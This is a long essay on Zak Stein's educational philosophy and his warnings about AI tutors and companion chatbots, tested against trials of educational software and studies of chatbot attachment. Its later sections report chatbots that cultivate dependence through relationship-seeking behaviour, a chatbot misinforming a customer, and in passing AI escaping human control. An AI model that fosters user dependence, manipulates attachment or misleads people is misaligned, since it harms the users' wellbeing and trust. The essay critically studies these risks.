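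Stein's plan for an educational hub network would apply the rule to a whole school system. Each school building would become a mixture of library, museum, shared workplace, computer lab and nursery. Suppose a fourteen-year-old named Maya wants to know why the river in her town floods more often than it used to. Software at the hub searches a list of local people and their skills, and finds a retired engineer and three other young people with the same question. They form a temporary class, which Stein calls a pop-up classroom. They watch one short video about rivers and go out to take measurements. Once a week they have a video call with five people doing the same work in another valley. The engineer notices that Maya can't read a graph properly and finds her a lesson at the right level. Maya doesn't need a final exam, because the engineer sees her work every week and the town wants the results.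 The next year she starts an apprenticeship with a surveyor.

Maya is an easy case because she arrives with a question. Stein promises that the hubs will work without coercion, yet he criticizes platforms that leave everything to the learner. Ivan Illich's *Deschooling Society* (1971) proposed networks to match learners with people willing to share their skills. Stein told Rutt that he was reviving Illich's ideas, but to restore teachers' authority. A good teacher may win over a child who isn't interested in anything. If that fails and the parents can't help, the child may stop coming, and compulsory schooling exists partly for such children.

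Stein later wrote in his 2019 essay that he had heard from many people already working on some version of the hub. When schools closed in 2020, he said they should have had such a network ready, like a backup generator. He said he had suggested it to some districts without success.

The hubs also depend on changes far outside education. Adults need free time to teach, and Stein favours a basic income or parental stipends, which would give them that time. The essay "Thirteen Social Miracles" gives a longer list of changes. Four of the miracles concern money: cancelling the debts of students and nations, a basic income, a decentralized safety net, and public regulation of finance. Three concern power: democracy in governments, workplaces and schools, worldwide disarmament, and an end to oppression. Another three would give nature legal and economic value for its own sake, make energy renewable,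 and reorganize land and farming. The last three are respect between religions, an end to alienation, and science that serves human beings.

Stein said on The Jim Rutt Show that this was a thought experiment, and that he didn't claim to know how to achieve each item. He includes a basic income because he thinks that while people must find paid work to live, schools will mostly prepare them for it, and human capital theory will seem like common sense. But the money from a basic income alone could end up with lenders or simply increase consumption, so he wants to reform finance and energy at the same time. His warning about side effects is reasonable, but making all these reforms a condition for better schools is too demanding, because a town could open its school workshop to retired engineers next month without waiting for disarmament.

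### The gifted child and the child left behind

Rutt thought Stein was too hard on the internet. By eleven, he had read all the interesting science books in his school and local libraries. He believed he would have learned far more, and far sooner, with Google Scholar, which searches academic papers. He could have taught himself calculus at thirteen with Khan Academy, a free collection of online lessons and exercises.

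Stein agreed that Khan Academy was an incredible resource and that the young Rutt would have done well with it, but he objected to the idea that seven hours a day in front of it could be an education. He cited Rawls's view that a just society arranges its basic institutions with the worst-off members in mind, and noted that many children don't direct their own learning and some are dealing with trauma. He compared Facebook to a park with a good basketball court that you can reach only by walking past drug dealers.

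Rawls's principle counts against a tool only if the tool leaves the worst-off children worse off than some workable alternative would. It isn't enough that gifted children gain more from it. For a child whose school is already failing, the alternative may be very poor.

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) tested such a case in Delhi in *Disrupting Education?* They held a lottery for free places at after-school centres among 619 pupils, mostly of middle-school age and from low-income families. Many were several years behind the curriculum their teachers were following. Each 90-minute session was split equally between software called Mindspark, which found the pupil's level and set work to match, and small-group work with a teaching assistant. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, which are large gains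 for so short a time. Weak and strong pupils gained about equally, but the gains made the most difference to the weakest, because similar children who lost the lottery had learned almost nothing at school that year.

This counts against the view that educational software mainly helps children like Rutt. The assistants may have contributed, though the researchers mostly credited the software because a Delhi tutoring programme with similar groups had shown no effect. But the centres also fit Stein's rule fairly well. The children went to a place with adults and classmates, the software followed a teaching sequence, and nobody was selling their attention.

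Where schools used computers in place of teachers or with little guidance, the results were worse. In *Complement or Substitute?* (2008), Leigh Linden studied a computer programme in Gujarat, India. Pupils who used it after school gained about 0.28 standard deviations in mathematics, while those who used it instead of ordinary lessons fell behind by 0.57. In Peru, Cristia and colleagues (2017) followed 319 rural primary schools, some of which received a laptop for every child, and found no improvement in mathematics or language after about fifteen months.

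The wider research on screens is also mixed. *An umbrella review of the benefits and risks associated with youths' interactions with electronic screens* (Sanders and colleagues, 2023) combined 102 meta-analyses covering more than 1.9 million participants. More screen use went with slightly lower literacy (a correlation of −0.14), but when parents watched with their children, the correlation was positive (0.15). Stein would predict this, but parents who have time to watch with a child probably also help with reading in other ways. Either correlation accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences in literacy between children.

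## How does the argument apply to AI, and does the evidence support it?

*Education in a Time Between Worlds* came out more than three years before ChatGPT. In interviews about the book, Stein describes AI mainly as a tool for running his educational hub network. In 2024 he told The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens, that machine learning could do the network's matching. This is his later description rather than the book's text. His warnings about machines that talk to children come from interviews between 2020 and 2026.

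### The robot teacher

Talking with Stein on The Jim Rutt Show in June 2020, Rutt wondered whether schools should try robots instead of screens. He had been reading the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene on how babies learn by following an adult's gaze. He had in mind Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could track people with its eyes and raise its eyebrows. Rutt said he might pass the idea to friends who had a robotics company, and Stein asked him not to.

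Rutt argued that good teachers are scarce, while a company can make any number of copies of a good robot. He thought children would soon treat the robot as alive. He suggested that by about 2030 the best robot might teach many children better than the adult they would otherwise get.

Stein accepted that a robot could hold a child's attention very well. But joint attention requires both parties to pay attention, and he thinks a computer has no attention to share. He called a robot a causal system, which can imitate choosing but never chooses. This part of his reply depends on a contested view of minds. Human brains are physical systems too, and many philosophers think that people make real choices even if every choice has a cause. If they are right, a robot could be a causal system and still choose. Rutt said he had already given a simulated deer a simple form of attention.

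Stein's other reasons against robot teachers don't depend on a theory of consciousness. He said the factory workers who were losing their jobs to robots should be the ones teaching children. A robot also can't be held responsible for what it does, and anyone who destroyed one would owe its owner money but wouldn't go to prison for murder. Finally, a robot that taught honestly would eventually have to tell the child that it was a robot.

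These reasons also have limits. A laid-off welder may be very good at teaching welding but bad with two-year-olds, and someone has to pay for the training. The objection about honesty applies only to a machine that poses as a person.

Rutt was right that very young children respond to robots. In *"Social" Robots Are Psychological Agents for Infants* (2010), Meltzoff and colleagues showed 64 eighteen-month-olds a humanoid robot. Infants who had watched it play an imitation game with an adult were much more likely to look where it turned its head than infants who hadn't. The experiment shows that a machine can direct a baby's gaze, but it can't establish whether the robot was attending to anything.

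### What Stein fears now

By 2024 AI was Stein's greatest worry. He said on the podcast The Great Simplification that AI personal assistants would become tutors and then take over much of parenting. He expected people to argue that parents had a duty to use the technology because augmented-reality glasses can monitor a child more closely than any mother can.

Stein gave a fuller list of dangers, including the loss of skills, in the May 2025 Jim Rutt Show episode *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*. Stein, who is dyslexic, had a pocket spellchecker as a boy that let him write words he had only heard, and he thinks it made him smarter. He compares such tools to a supplement that helps a weightlifter build lasting muscle, and contrasts them with an exoskeleton, which lifts the weight without making the wearer stronger. AI can work either way. An experienced programmer who uses it may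 get rusty, but a beginner may never learn to program, even though both produce the same software.

Rutt replied that people have always dropped old skills as they built on top of them. In 1984 he wouldn't hire a programmer who couldn't check the machine code a compiler produced, but someone selling roses on a website today doesn't need that skill. Stein agreed that the question is what to hand over. He would keep whatever connects a child, an adult and the world they are learning about.

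Another danger concerns attachment, the bond that leads a child to seek safety with a caregiver. Stein argues that a parent's attention means something partly because parents have so little to spare, whereas a chatbot is always available. In their conversation, Rutt added that people have only so much attention to give, and that if most of what they once gave each other goes to machines, their characters may form differently.

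Stein thinks conversation matters even more, because people take on obligations when they speak. If he promises Rutt a glass of water next week and forgets, Rutt can hold it against him. A chatbot can produce the same sentence without promising anything. Stein asked who is responsible when a machine lies to a child. An early legal answer came in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about a refund. But the ruling puts the obligation on the company, whereas any bond a child forms is with the chatbot.

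Stein also fears that children will treat a machine as their authority on what is true. Small children think their parents know everything, and later learn otherwise. A chatbot that answers any question in one confident voice could restore their belief in an all-knowing authority, and its owner can change the answers. Rutt found the best models more useful than sending a doctoral student to the library for three days. Stein also uses them to look things up, but he objects when people ask them how to live.

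In 2024 Stein had gone further, calling the good life a "non-computable problem" that human brains somehow solve. In computer science, a problem is non-computable if no procedure can give the right answer in every case. Stein offers no proof that advising people about life is non-computable, and human mentors don't always give the right advice either.

Rutt's best objection was the one he had made in 2020. He remembered a brilliant biology teacher and asked why every fifteen-year-old shouldn't have a copy of that teacher. He added that many parents are bad at raising children, and that small communities could build tutors that taught their own traditions. Stein answered that this would make it easy to raise children in a cult, and asked why nobody was using the technology to produce more teachers like Rutt's. That is a good question, but it doesn't address what to do for a child whose school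 has no such teacher this year.

### Bonding with a machine that can't attend

Stein's emphasis has changed since 2020, when he said that a child who knows the teacher is a robot isn't sharing attention with it. He now warns that children will bond with the machine anyway. These claims are consistent because a bond, unlike shared attention, can be one-sided, as when fans weep for a celebrity who never knew they existed.

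Harry Harlow's experiments on rhesus monkeys are an extreme case. Infants separated from their mothers clung to a cloth-covered dummy and ran to it when frightened, and many grew up unable to mate or care for their young. But in *Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (1962), Harlow and Margaret Kuenne Harlow reported that infants with a dummy who also played with other young monkeys for twenty minutes a day developed almost normally. The lack of company, rather than the bond with the dummy, seems to have harmed the others. If children are similar, the main question about a chatbot is whether it replaces time with other people.

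The later view weakens one of Stein's remedies, which is for a chatbot to keep reminding users that it is a machine. He often tells the story of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a therapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, let his secretary try it, and she soon asked him to leave the room, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was. A reminder may therefore not stop a seven-year-old from treating a chatbot like a person.

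In 2026 Stein proposed a mechanism for the worst cases. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, he thinks people read one another's feelings with mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same. In his account, a chatbot has no feelings to read, so someone who spends hours a day trying to read them may damage the system that keeps them in touch with reality. This is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to understanding other people. Novel readers also spend hours imagining the feelings of people who don't exist, though a chatbot, unlike a novel, can tell a user that he has discovered the secrets of the universe.

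Stein thinks such breakdowns are the visible part of a larger problem. He expects many more people to develop attachment disorders too mild to diagnose, in which they would rather confide in a machine than in a friend or parent.

### Designing a duller machine

Stein wants AI that doesn't seem like a person. On The Jim Rutt Show he said it could still use ordinary language, but it shouldn't say "I" or discuss the user's private life. A physics tutor should refuse to talk about anything except physics. He would set an age limit for products that do imitate a person, perhaps for entertainment. He also wants companies to show that prolonged use is safe for the brain and that an AI tutor acts in the learner's interest, since a company could run experiments on pupils without telling them.

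In a January 2026 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Stein added two rules: the machine should be more boring than the people around it, and people should give the praise. For example, software might detect that a girl has mastered fractions and alert her teacher, who then congratulates her. In March 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System (with Zak Stein)*, he discussed "cognitive security" tools, which are meant to protect people's judgement and relationships from AI.

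Some of this is already happening. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine.

Stein doesn't expect companies to make their products duller voluntarily, because users stay longer with a machine that acts like a friend. In 2024 he proposed an AI Emergency Education Act, on the scale of American spending on science teaching after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It would regulate AI and put more teachers in schools.

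### What the tutoring trials found

The fear about lost skills has the best evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-written hints, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books and notes. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

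This is what Stein means by an exoskeleton. Many pupils had just asked for the answers, and they didn't realize they had learned less. Adults can also learn less when they rely on AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Within the AI group, those who had asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code.

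An AI tutor that makes students do the thinking can get very different results. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. The tutor led them through steps their instructors had designed. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in 49 minutes instead of an hour. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that learning requires a human teacher in the room. But the students were adults at a highly selective university, had one lesson of each kind, and took the test straight afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether six-year-olds could learn this way for years.

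*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) also came close to testing Stein's own design rule. It gave human tutors an AI that suggested what they might say next and never spoke to the child. In an experiment with about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren, pupils whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the weakest tutors. This answers part of Rutt's worry about mediocre teachers, since the AI improved results without replacing the tutors.

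Carefully designed trials may overstate the technology's benefits. Drawing on interviews with 120 teachers and students, the education researcher Justin Reich said on a podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity that gains from new school technology are usually modest and go mostly to affluent schools.

### Do companions make people lonely?

One in three American teenagers uses a chatbot daily, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. Using chatbots for company is less common, and the figure depends on the question asked. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. A third of those users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens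 Use and View AI* (2026) found that only 12 per cent of teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

The Center for Humane Technology's *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026) makes the bigger claim that therapy and companionship have become the main use of AI. A *Harvard Business Review* article ranked them first in 2025, based on posts in online forums, where people write about what moves them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sampled about a million conversations and found that 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They excluded users who said they were under 18, and other apps exist purely for companionship, so the share among teenagers could be much higher.

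It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause loneliness. Stein told Rutt that the companies' own research had already shown that they do, referring to work by OpenAI and MIT. He compared this to a tobacco firm announcing that its cigarettes cause cancer, but the evidence of cause is far stronger for tobacco. In the experimental part of the OpenAI and MIT work, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers assigned participants types of conversation, not amounts of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Participants' average loneliness fell slightly.

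In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that a short chat with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as a chat with another person. But relief after fifteen minutes doesn't show what happens after a year, and a companion could relieve loneliness and still be habit-forming.

The best support for Stein's concern about design comes from *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In trials with more than 3,500 adults, the researchers varied a model's relationship-seeking behavior to test its effects on users. Moderate levels produced the most attachment. Over a month, people enjoyed the conversations less but kept wanting them, and their mental and social health didn't improve. This suggests that a product can keep people wanting to use it without helping them. These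 effects still fall short of the attachment disorders Stein predicts, and none of the participants were children.

### Collecting the cases

Stein founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition to gather better evidence. It aims to document harms, help clinicians recognize and treat them, and advise designers and lawmakers. Fairplay (2026), an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, announced in February that it was joining the launch. Other backers include the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and its psychologist Mitch Prinstein. Prinstein (2025) had told a US Senate committee that technology was changing much faster than research, and that lawmakers needn't wait for long-term studies.

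The coalition asks people to describe anonymously how long conversations with AI changed them or someone they know. Stein has also read transcripts and interviewed people in dozens of cases. This evidence can show how a harmful conversation develops and what a safer model should have done at each point, but not how common the harm is, because people who came to no harm have little reason to respond. The form is also open only to adults, although Stein is most concerned about early childhood.

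OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) that about 0.07 per cent of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that meant more than half a million and more than a million people respectively. But some of those with psychosis or mania would have been ill anyway, and the estimate doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed.

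A therapist who replied to the Center for Humane Technology article argued, against Stein, that people turn to AI companions because their communities have already fallen apart, and that the companions then make things worse. A child with a teddy bear, by contrast, still has a family around him. On this view, better design would not address the original loneliness. Stein could accept much of this, since he told Rutt that the crisis in parenting had been building since the 1970s.

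### A different fear from losing control

Stein's largest claim is that a generation could grow up socializing more with machines than with people, and that its members and their elders might then no longer see each other as the same kind of moral being. He calls this speciation and takes the idea from Habermas, who feared a similar rift if parents designed their children's genes. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow children from infancy into adulthood and compare those who relied heavily on machines with otherwise similar children who didn't. Trials that last an hour or a month are too short. Teenagers seem far from socializing mostly with machines at present. In the Common Sense survey, 80 per cent of those who used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with AI, and 6 per cent did the reverse. But these teenagers learned to speak before such products existed,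 and children born in 2026 may use them while learning to speak.

Most fears of AI catastrophe concern systems that escape human control and act against people's wishes. Stein takes that danger seriously, but on The Great Simplification he distinguished the death of humanity, in which everyone dies, from "the death of our humanity", in which people live on but lose what made them human. The second could happen even if AI always obeyed people, because they might not want to turn it off. Parents would choose the AI tutor, children would love it, and test scores might rise.

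He also thinks that efforts to prevent one danger could bring on the other. A government frightened of extinction might monitor and condition everyone's behaviour until nobody could do anything dangerous. Stein compares this to a world-sized version of a Skinner box, the cage in which psychologists train rats with rewards.
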